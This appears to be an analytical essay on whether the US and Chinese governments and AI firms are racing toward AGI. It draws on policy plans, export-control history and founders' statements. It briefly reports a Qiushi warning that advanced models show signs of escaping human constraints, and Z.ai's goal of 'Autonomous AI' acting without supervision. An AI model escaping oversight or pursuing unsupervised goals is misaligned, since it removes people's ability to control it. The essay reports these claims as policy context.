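A funding program's numerical targets are harder to misread than the names of the technologies it supports. The Skeptic points out that China's industry ministry later made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centers with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips, about 100 times as many. The ministry would hardly have chosen such a small target if it believed it was funding a race to AGI, unless the real effort was somewhere else.

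### The case that Beijing wants useful AI everywhere

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. According to Chan (2026), they want AI to make a wide range of industries and services more productive. His evidence comes mainly from three sets of plans:

- The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which the State Council set out to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.
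- The "AI Plus" (or "AI+") initiative, which the government had included in its annual work report by 2024. It covers manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.
- The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. It gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, which are also a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

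Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reads Chinese policy similarly. In the interview *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says Xi sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, whereas Americans treat every new result as a clue to how close AGI is. Sheehan also says AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most. In early 2025, ChinaTalk still described it as one priority among many. If both judgments are right, AI became more important to Beijing within about eighteen months while its stated purpose stayed the same.

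Party writers make the same case to their own readers. In June 2026 the journal *Hongqi Wengao* printed three essays under the title "The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?" (红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026)). In one, Yang Jianlei quotes the Five-Year Plan's call to "deepen and expand" AI+ and describes AI as a new tool of production with no consciousness. Yang thinks both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgments.

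These texts are hard to interpret mainly because China might have written them regardless of its aims. Chan himself says that limited access to chips and capital, as well as policy, pushed Chinese companies toward efficient models and physical products. A government that wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also praise efficiency and factory robots.

An observer can separate what Beijing wants from what it can get only by looking at a case in which it had a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes one. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing restricted imports of them to favor its own chip industry. A government sprinting to AGI would probably have wanted the chips. The restriction is better evidence of Beijing's aims than its official plans are, because Beijing gave up chips it could have imported. However, a government preparing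 for a long race might also put a secure domestic supply ahead of a quick gain.

China's crash program is for chips. Chan describes the drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency as "Manhattan Project-like", a phrase the American congressional commission also applied to AGI in 2024. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. An American who heard that China had started a Manhattan Project in AI hardware could easily take it for a race to AGI, but a country that had just lost access to foreign chips would want its own whether or not it was racing to AGI.

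### The case that Beijing is moving toward AGI

ChinaTalk's Believer relies on official acts as well as company founders' ambitions. The table lists the official evidence beside the Skeptic's replies.

| Evidence that Beijing is racing | The Skeptic's reply |
|---|---|
| The 2017 plan aimed at world leadership by 2030 | Officials then favored facial recognition, self-driving cars and industrial automation. An AI "megaproject" of about $300 million turned into dozens of small research projects |
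| Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives | The details mostly concern health care, city management and similar applications |
| DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025 | Leaders meet many companies, and hardware makers got the best seats |
| The Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | The money also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. It comes to $28 billion a year, against an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate, an American data center project |
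| A state chip fund raised $47 billion | Economic or military worries could justify it without AGI |

ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy. I would discount one of the Skeptic's arguments, though. -

The comparison with Stargate is between a Chinese state bank and private American investors, so it shows more about who pays for AI in each country than about what each government wants. The Skeptic also notes that Baidu had to wait months in 2023 for a license to release its chatbot publicly. Requiring a license did sacrifice speed, but the rule applied to public release, and a laboratory could keep training models while it waited.

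One piece of the Believer's evidence gets no direct answer. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. A government with no interest in AGI could still have let a prominent scientist write this, but a government racing to build it would have been more likely to.

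Some official statements are useless as evidence for either side. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. The Skeptic takes this as a sign of caution and the Believer takes it as diplomacy, but a government would have good reason to say it whether it was racing or being cautious.

ChinaTalk wrote that a new tone in public statements and a radical centralization of resources could signal a change. By autumn 2026, the new tone was becoming visible. Thompson writes that certainty about China's lack of interest in AGI "is weakening", citing ambitions at DeepSeek and a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that could govern its own improvement. The evidence of centralization is still mainly about chips.

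Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, poses the most serious challenge to the diffusion case. Qian finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. If Beijing shares the scientists' view, a plan to put AI into factories could also be a plan for AGI. The robots and AI+ projects that Chan cites as evidence against a race would then fit both aims, and their likelihood ratio would fall toward 1. Qian warns that each country pictures AGI in terms of its own strengths, so "neither is well-positioned enough to recognize what the other is actually building".

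However, scientists' expectations are not government policy, and China would want factory robots even if it were not pursuing AGI. The official texts through mid-2026 support Chan's reading better than the Believer's, but they do not rule out a slower approach to AGI, which Beijing would not need to announce.

### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On November 16, 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed an essay under the name Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

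The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The translation also matters, because some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself.

The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September, after a week of American warnings that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of a different danger, that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026).

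The November essay does not by itself show that China wants restraint, because a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it might also race for it. The illustrative figures below cover three kinds of government. In the last column, a government that does not expect AGI soon is more likely to print the warning because it wants to look responsible before a summit.

| Beijing's position | Probability before the essay | Chance of printing the warning | Probability after | Probability after, if the summit was a motive |
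|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not expect AGI soon | 0.50 | 0.05 (0.25 with the summit motive) | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Expects AGI and is racing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Expects AGI and wants limits | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The essay appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the summit could plausibly have motivated it. That would make it weaker evidence of any change in belief. Otherwise, the essay makes restraint much more likely, but also a race slightly more likely.

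Qing Yuan's recommendations are milder than the warning. The essay calls for firm safety limits and human control, but also for room for industry to experiment, and it does not propose slowing AI development. It criticizes "certain countries" for export controls. It also suggests that governments begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, arguing that rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon. This is reasonable diplomacy, but a government that expected an early threat to human survival would probably ask for more.

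### American plans under the same test

The congressional commission's call for an AGI "Manhattan Project" shows that influential Americans wanted a race, and Gao Wen's article shows that an influential Chinese scientist saw AI as a contest between great powers, but neither text committed a government to anything.

The Trump administration's main plan, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, is less about AGI than its language of "dominance" might suggest. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (The White House, 2026) lists its three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (The White House, 2025). Trump also signed an order that month to promote exports of complete American AI systems. A government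 that mainly wanted growth and foreign customers could have adopted the same policies.

ChinaTalk's Skeptic doubts that China is racing to build AGI because its official plans focus on applications and it has no central AGI project. The American plans focus on infrastructure, exports and regulation, and they do not set up a central AGI project either, so the same argument should count against an American race. An analyst who applies it to only one country is probably relying on a prior belief about that country, as Brzezinski and Weinberger did about the Soviet Union. The two countries differ most clearly in how much their companies spend.

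American officials' remarks are more alarming than their plans. Sheehan reports that Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this and says nuclear security specialists do too. But if senior officials believe it, their government has a strong reason to race. A Chinese reader could not be sure Bessent meant it, since he may have exaggerated to win support at home. Still, a government with no interest in racing would be less likely to talk this way.

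American rules changed in 2026 before the rhetoric did. The Action Plan had called for removing burdensome regulations, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against a patchwork of state AI laws, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In June 2026 he told federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI, mainly for cybersecurity. He asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

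The cut from 90 days to a month shows what the administration gave up when safety and business conflicted. The press reported the draft along with the order, whereas historians of the First World War had to wait decades for drafts of German policy.

### "Super Intelligence" and its Chinese readers

In a speech at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, Trump introduced "super intelligence" as his new name for AI and vowed to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he made the name official and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them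 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" is very weak evidence of a plan to build machines beyond human ability. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's view that Trump wanted to rebrand AI amid calls to restrain it. A president could want to do that whether or not he was racing to build such machines. The accord also reveals little about aims, because it was voluntary. A headline that Political Wire quotes calls it "morally binding", so a company that broke its word would face no legal penalty.

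China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the new term, "super intelligence", and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This polite answer does not show how Chinese officials understood the change. Three Chinese writers offered fuller but conflicting interpretations of American policy that autumn.

Mei Yang sees national mobilization in Trump's change of label from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". *从"人工智能"到"超级智能"* (梅, 2026) argues that Washington is turning AI from a field of private innovation into a project of national strategy. Mei also sees the new name as a "firewall" that separates today's industry, which the administration wants to expand, from the risks of some future system. The term is ambiguous for Chinese readers, since 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*) can mean either Trump's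 label or a machine far beyond human ability.

Mei's better evidence is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in early October. The director of national intelligence leads it, it reports directly to the president, and its members come from intelligence, trade regulation, defense research and government administration. Assigning senior people takes more effort than changing a name. But a government that feared AI accidents or foreign attacks would also want such a body. Mei compares it to the cross-department leading groups that are common in China, so it may look more like mobilization to a Chinese reader than to an American one. Mei also mentions pressure for regulation and public worry about the cost of data centers, which could explain the new name even if the government had no foreign aim.

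Writing in a Chinese policy journal, Jiang Yuhao argued that a new name could not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang also thought that current models could handle only explicit, repetitive work, which was already hard to maintain in a year when AI was solving major problems in mathematics. Jiang's view still matters because an official who agreed with it would see little point in racing.

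*从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), an article on AI and world order published six days before Trump's order, describes a divided American government. Zhou Li thought Washington was abandoning its hands-off approach, and noted that Bessent had encouraged talks about moving roughly 5 percent of leading AI companies' shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. Yet the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk even as the American military reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran. Zhou took this as a sign of deep conflict over who controls AI.

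These writers are not the Chinese government, and their published views may differ from what officials read in private. But they disagree about American intentions, much as Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions. Americans can find published support for assuming that Beijing must see the United States as racing, or that Beijing must see it as bluffing.

### From "exactly where it is" to "joint guardrails"

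In early September, Singer (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the United States and China could not yet agree on which AI risks were most serious. On September 24, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump posted that Super Intelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026).

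Trump may have meant by this remark that he wanted no new limits on the technology, or that he wanted to keep America's lead. Together with his UN speech and his reported reluctance to add guardrails, the remark suggests that he did not expect an agreement on limits. Two days later the governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which required neither side to limit anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. He also said superintelligence "may be too super". Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

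A president who planned to evade any limits could have made the same announcement. Trump said the countries were going to create guardrails, but he did not say what they would forbid or who would check them. Bessent's point about military decisions is more specific, but it would require little sacrifice if neither army planned to hand such decisions to a machine. The announcement is slightly more informative because Trump had earlier presented freedom from restraint as a way to stay ahead, and he risked looking inconsistent to supporters who agreed with him.

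### What changed, and when

The record is easier to judge if changes in words stand apart from changes in money, rules or organization.

| Date | Government | Change in words | Change in money, rules or organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China | A goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 | A "megaproject" of about $300 million |
| Spring 2023 | China | The Politburo uses 通用人工智能 | A later funding round with targets of 1,024 GPUs |
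| January to July 2025 | United States | "Dominance" and the AI Action Plan | Nearly a hundred federal actions, and support for exports |
| Early 2026 | China | The Five-Year Plan extends AI+ | Priority for chips and embodied AI |
| June 2026 | United States | More emphasis on security | Wider federal oversight, and a request for early access to models |
| September 2026 | China | Dismissal of American "fearmongering" | The agreement to hold a dialogue |
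| September to October 2026 | United States | "Super Intelligence", to leave "exactly where it is" | The dialogue, a voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force |
| November 2026 | China | A warning about human survival | No new rule or budget in the essay |
| November 2026 | United States | "Joint guardrails" | No new rule or budget in the announcement |

On this evidence, China's main aim has not changed. Its plans have promoted AI in industry since 2017, and the largest shift in resources, toward domestic chips, came in response to American export controls. The *Qiushi* essay may reflect a new belief about what AI could become. If so, what Beijing funds or forbids should change too, and observers should wait for that before concluding that its aim is different.

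The American aim of staying ahead has also lasted since January 2025. The administration has changed its view of how much oversight is compatible with that aim, and the June order shows that this change began before Trump spoke of guardrails. So the move from September to November was mainly a change in words, with a small change in diplomacy. That judgment would be wrong if the guardrails became binding limits on training or deployment by American companies.

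The summits also explain much of the timing of these statements. Trump visited Beijing in May, received Xi in Washington in September and met him in Shenzhen in November. The UN speech came two days before the Washington meeting, and the *Qiushi* essay three days before the one in Shenzhen. When leaders meet so often, officials have frequent reasons to say something new. An observer who treats each statement as independent evidence of a change in aims will count the effect of the summit schedule several times.

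### The pace of change compared with war aims

Judged by public statements alone, aims for AI seem to change much faster than war aims. Trump's language went from "exactly where it is" to "joint guardrails" in 57 days, and China went from dismissing "fearmongering" to publishing a warning about human survival in about nine weeks. In the First World War, the German parliament took almost three years to call for a peace without forcible annexations.

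Public statements were a poor guide to German aims as well. Bethmann-Hollweg kept promising annexations in public after he had privately retreated from them, so a foreign reader of his speeches would have thought his aims more stable than they were. A reader of Trump's speeches in 2026 risks the opposite mistake, because his statements changed quickly while most of the policy stayed the same. Historians can compare German speeches with German files, but nobody outside the two governments can yet make that comparison for AI.

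War also forces governments to revise their aims as armies advance and retreat, so the end of the Cold War may be a fairer comparison. Reagan and Shultz took about three years after Gorbachev came to power in 1985 to conclude that Soviet aims had changed, which gave them time to check his speeches against his actions. If AI statements keep changing every two months, a government that spends three years checking one will then have about eighteen newer ones to explain.

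## Whose intentions count when companies build the technology

Official plans and speeches cover only part of what a country may do with AI, because companies build most of it. Unlike Thyssen, who needed the German army to get foreign ore fields, the founder of an AI laboratory can pursue AGI with investors' money and without any government decision.

A company's aims may differ from its government's, so a foreign observer who reads the government correctly can still be surprised. Suppose five companies in a country are capable of building AGI, and each has a 30 percent chance of seriously trying. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 83 percent, even if the government has no interest in AGI.

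The government may also become interested later. A company could build a powerful model to sell to banks, and its government could then demand the model for the army. To judge that risk, an observer needs to know how much control the government has over its companies and how easily civilian technology reaches the armed forces.

### Kot's two variables

Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), builds a theory of technology rivalry on these two questions. Hickey and others had treated distinguishability mainly as a property of a technology. Kot thinks this is incomplete because governments also care who has the technology. Taiwan has long dominated advanced chipmaking, but Washington worries much more about China's progress.

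Kot's first variable, state-business relations, is how far private companies have to serve the state's objectives. Evidence includes who owns a company's shares, who sits on its board and how much it depends on state loans. The second, civil-military integration, is how far the civilian economy and the arms industry share technology, factories and people. Signs of integration include an army that buys many commercial products and an arms maker that has become a civilian company.

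State control and integration can vary separately, since a state-owned company might make only consumer goods and a private contractor only weapons. Kot expects Washington to restrict exports to China more tightly when it sees more of either.

Kot also compares the resulting security dilemma with the classic one. Both assume rational states that are unsure of each other's intentions and have no authority above them.

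| | Classic security dilemma | Dual-use security dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| What causes alarm | A rival's growing military strength | A rival's growing dual-use technology |
| What is uncertain | Whether weapons are for attack or defense | Whether a technology will have a military use at all, and if so, whether for attack or defense |
| Where capabilities come from | Mostly each state's own resources | Partly trade and supply chains that the rivals share |
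| Usual response | An arms buildup | Economic measures such as export controls |

Because the rivals trade with each other, one can slow the other's program by refusing to sell to it, but the intent behind the refusal is also open to interpretation. Kot notes that scholars disagree on whether an export control is defensive, because it keeps technology from a rival's army, or offensive, because it holds back the rival's industry. American officials said their chip controls of October 2022 were aimed at China's military. A semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

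### American export controls since the 1990s

Kot tested the theory by process tracing, which means checking whether the supposed cause was at work at each step in a chain of decisions. The decisions were about American sales of dual-use technology to China. Kot took tighter controls as a sign that Washington felt more threatened.

During the Korean War the United States stopped nearly all trade with China, assuming that anything that helped China's economy would help its army. It kept the embargo until 1971. In the 1980s the difference between civilian and military buyers again hardly mattered, because the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. It even sold China torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells.

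The difference became important after 1989, when the United States banned arms sales to China over the killing of protesters in Beijing. American companies still wanted to sell computers there, so Washington tried to separate civilian buyers from military ones. Under rules from 1996, the most powerful computer a civilian buyer in China could get without a license was three and a half times as powerful as the one a military buyer could get.

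This policy worked only if officials could tell the buyers apart. China's market reforms made that seem possible, and Kot thinks wishful thinking helped. In 1998 Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain to former president George H. W. Bush that China was reorganizing its state companies as corporations, not privatizing them. Bush reportedly answered that "we know what's going on". Chinese leaders had told foreigners fairly plainly that they did not intend to copy Western capitalism, but many did not believe them. In 2005 a subsidiary of CETC, a Chinese state group with military customers, formed a joint venture with the American defense contractor Harris. The venture reportedly made military-grade communications equipment.

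Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese state tightened its control over business. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and in 2018 the government told all domestically listed companies to set up Communist Party cells. The US government gradually stopped trying to distinguish among Chinese buyers. As late as 2020, American companies sold China about $22.6 billion of goods involving controlled dual-use technology, nearly 98 percent of it without a license. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all buyers in China.

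### What the Entity List counts

Exporters need a license to send specified American technology to the foreign organizations on the Entity List. Kot collected the list's entries with a computer program and used a language model to sort them by the reason American officials gave. In April 2025 Russia had the most entries, with 1,083, followed by China with 1,065 and the United Arab Emirates with 185.

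| Reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion of goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 66 percent of the increase. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined the list in January 2025 after American officials alleged it was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*.

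These figures show the reasons officials gave, which may not be why they acted. Huawei's listing in May 2019 set the precedent for many that followed. Officials mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, but Kot says they also wanted concessions from China in trade talks. An allegation of military ties can also be weak. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued over its inclusion on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon removed it.

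### The limits of one case

Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot establish a general theory. A more serious problem is that hostility could cause both the tight controls and the belief that Chinese companies serve the state. During the Korean War, for example, Americans probably had little interest in looking for independent Chinese businesses. Kot says the best test would compare two periods that were equally hostile but differed in how easily companies could be distinguished from the state, and doubts that such a pair exists.

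The mid-1990s come fairly close. Relations worsened during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, yet Washington loosened its computer export controls in 1996, while China's private sector was growing. This supports Kot's theory, but American officials had another reason to loosen them, since companies in allied countries would otherwise have made the sales.

Events since Kot's thesis fit its theory less well. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions, although Chinese companies had not become visibly more independent of the state. Trade bargaining is a more likely explanation. These events limit the theory but don't refute it, because Kot does not claim to have found the only cause of American policy.

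The thesis also covers only American perceptions, mostly through English-language sources. Kot suggests that Chinese officials trained in Marxism may never have expected American business and government to be separate. Kot does not try to establish whether Washington judged Chinese companies correctly. Bush apparently overestimated their independence from the state, and American officials today could be underestimating it.

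### Military-civil fusion on paper and in practice

Much of the American suspicion concerns military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing its economy and its armed forces together. Hu Jintao proposed it in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2016 and the next year created a commission to coordinate it. Under the policy, arms makers move into civilian markets and civilian companies supply the armed forces. In the late 2010s, Chinese officials began using the term "integrated national strategic system" instead, so an analyst who searched only for the old name might wrongly conclude that the policy was fading.

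Observers disagree about how well fusion works. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the US government in a public comment that fusion would "ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation" (FDD 2025). The evidence Kot collects does not support so broad a claim. By an official Chinese count, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016.

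AI may be an exception. Kot recounts that Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, about 61 percent of which were private technology companies. This is compatible with the official count, because a military can depend on private companies for AI even if few private companies work for it. Most of the suppliers were small, and two-thirds were founded in 2010 or later. The study therefore does not show that the military was getting Alibaba's or other large companies' best models, though published contracts would not reveal secret work.

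FDD's claim is more plausible as a warning about what Beijing could do in future. A company that now sells nothing to the army might have little choice but to hand over its model if officials demanded it. But some scholars Kot cites find that the Party's influence over private companies has been more rhetorical than practical, so the state's everyday control may be weaker than the laws imply.

Military-civil fusion is reasonable evidence that Beijing wants its army to benefit from civilian AI, but much weaker evidence that it wants to dominate other countries, since states that seek only security want modern armies too. Kot cites Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defense industry and finds that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defense innovation than in Chinese. American AI companies have also become more willing to work with the military.

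### What Chinese founders say they are building

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke to investors online for four hours. A transcript appeared on the Chinese internet in July, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of it. Liang has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended a second funding round partly because online reports of Liang's remarks had frustrated him. A founder would be more likely to react this way to a real leak than to a forgery. They separately report that Liang told investors he was pursuing AGI, so the evidence for his main aim does not depend on the transcript.

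According to the transcript, Liang wants each model to help DeepSeek build the next one, which he considers the fastest route to AGI. This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, because the AI still works alongside people. Liang expects AGI to arrive without a critical point, though progress may accelerate as AI speeds up research. If he is right, there may be no single event from which foreign observers could tell that DeepSeek has reached AGI.

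Some of Liang's remarks are credible because investors would not have liked them, and a founder who only wanted to raise money would have had good reason to leave them out. He said that nobody had yet found a working method for continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge, which he regards as the central problem. He also said that model companies would not make windfall profits.

Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money, roughly $3 billion, into a round of more than 50 billion yuan. The South China Morning Post says this would let him keep control of the company. Earlier speculation had a state chip fund leading the round. The investment may be a less costly signal of his commitment to AGI than it looks, because he may recover the money many times over. His estimated fortune more than doubled to $36 billion after the round.

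DeepSeek's neglect of its products is better evidence of its priorities. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the company considered closing its consumer products in 2025, and that management tries to leave researchers half their working time for projects they choose themselves. A company that mainly wanted quick revenue probably wouldn't do either.

None of this shows that Beijing shares Liang's aim. He told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", although Sinocism (2026) lists a national AI fund that contributed 1 billion yuan, about 2 percent of the round. ChinaTalk interprets his remark as an assurance to investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully. Liang also said that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support China's own hardware industry, which suits Beijing. Nobody raised the dangers of AGI during the four-hour discussion.

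Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, defines AGI far more ambitiously than most. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes AGI as the sum total of human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. The company expects models to progress from chat to coding, then to longer tasks, professional work and finally "Autonomous AI", which would pursue long-term objectives without supervision. It places its own work in the middle of this sequence and says the last step depends on whether a model can judge the correctness of its own output.

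Moonshot was talking about AGI before the current boom in its business. In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translated interview from February 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described a mix of OpenAI's idealism about technology and ByteDance's approach to business. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and globalization, and that other Chinese laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement in their earnings calls. He added that he was unusual in taking these ambitions so seriously.

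A company can also work toward recursive self-improvement without using the term. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that MiniMax, a Chinese company its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute announced a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, and the institute described its research in terms of the government's AI+ policy.

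Qian argues that such ideas are moving from researchers to the government. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo session chaired by Xi. If Qian is right, what Chinese laboratories want now may be a better guide to Beijing's later aims than its current plans are. But leaders hear many briefings, and Qian also reports that their near-term priorities are still practical.

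### American missions and a proposal for limits

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic says it wants the world to make a safe transition to transformative AI. Neither mission is about American power, so a Chinese analyst who took them literally would learn almost nothing about Washington's aims.

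The leaders of both companies have made specific statements about AI self-improvement, which reveal more about what the companies are working on than their missions do. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as the target for AI that can build its successor without human help, according to Qian. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that models good at coding and research would help produce the next generation, in a cycle that speeds itself up.

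On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, as the measure. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

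OpenAI gave up nothing by making this proposal, so a company that intended to race could have made it too, expecting competitors to refuse or hoping to slow them down. The proposal is still more informative than a mission statement because it offers a measure, and other companies can respond with figures. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic did so four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he warned that companies could easily game the measure and that it missed much of what makes models capable.

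The proposal could bind laboratories if they accepted limits and let outsiders check their compliance, but it would not bind the American government, which might want a more capable model for itself.

### Hype and legal liability

Founders who talk about AGI are often trying to raise money. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, described his route to AGI in an interview just before the company sold shares to the public, and Qian concedes that skeptics may dismiss this as hype. Qian replies that academics and state-linked scientists describe a similar route. Their agreement is some evidence that Zhang's account is more than hype, but they also compete for funding and read one another's work, so it is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

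A stock-market filing should be more reliable than an interview. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance makes it an offence to publish materially false or misleading information that is likely to make people trade, if the publisher knows the information is false or misleading or is reckless about whether it is. Suppose a laboratory seriously pursuing AGI says so with probability 0.9, and one that is not makes the same claim with probability 0.6. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the fear of prosecution cut the second probability to 0.3, the ratio would rise to 3.

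However, the law has little effect on statements that nobody can prove false. It would be hard to convict a director of falsely claiming to want AGI. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* estimates a long-term market of about $30 trillion for AI, then warns that the figure is rough and investors should not rely on it. The results are unaudited, and the stock exchange takes no responsibility for the announcement's contents.

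The company's claims about money and engineering are easier to check. Z.ai reports spending 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in six months, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan. It also reports that an agent built on its GLM-5.3 model helped engineers speed up the software that runs its models, and halved the development time for some components. It says this was the first time its model had improved the system that hosts it.

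A company that only wanted to sell better coding software might report the same facts, and coding was already Z.ai's main source of revenue. Filings are therefore better evidence of how fast a company is moving than of what it ultimately wants.

### When a government and a company disagree

A foreign observer can learn how much control a state has over companies by looking at what happens when one refuses it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

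The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

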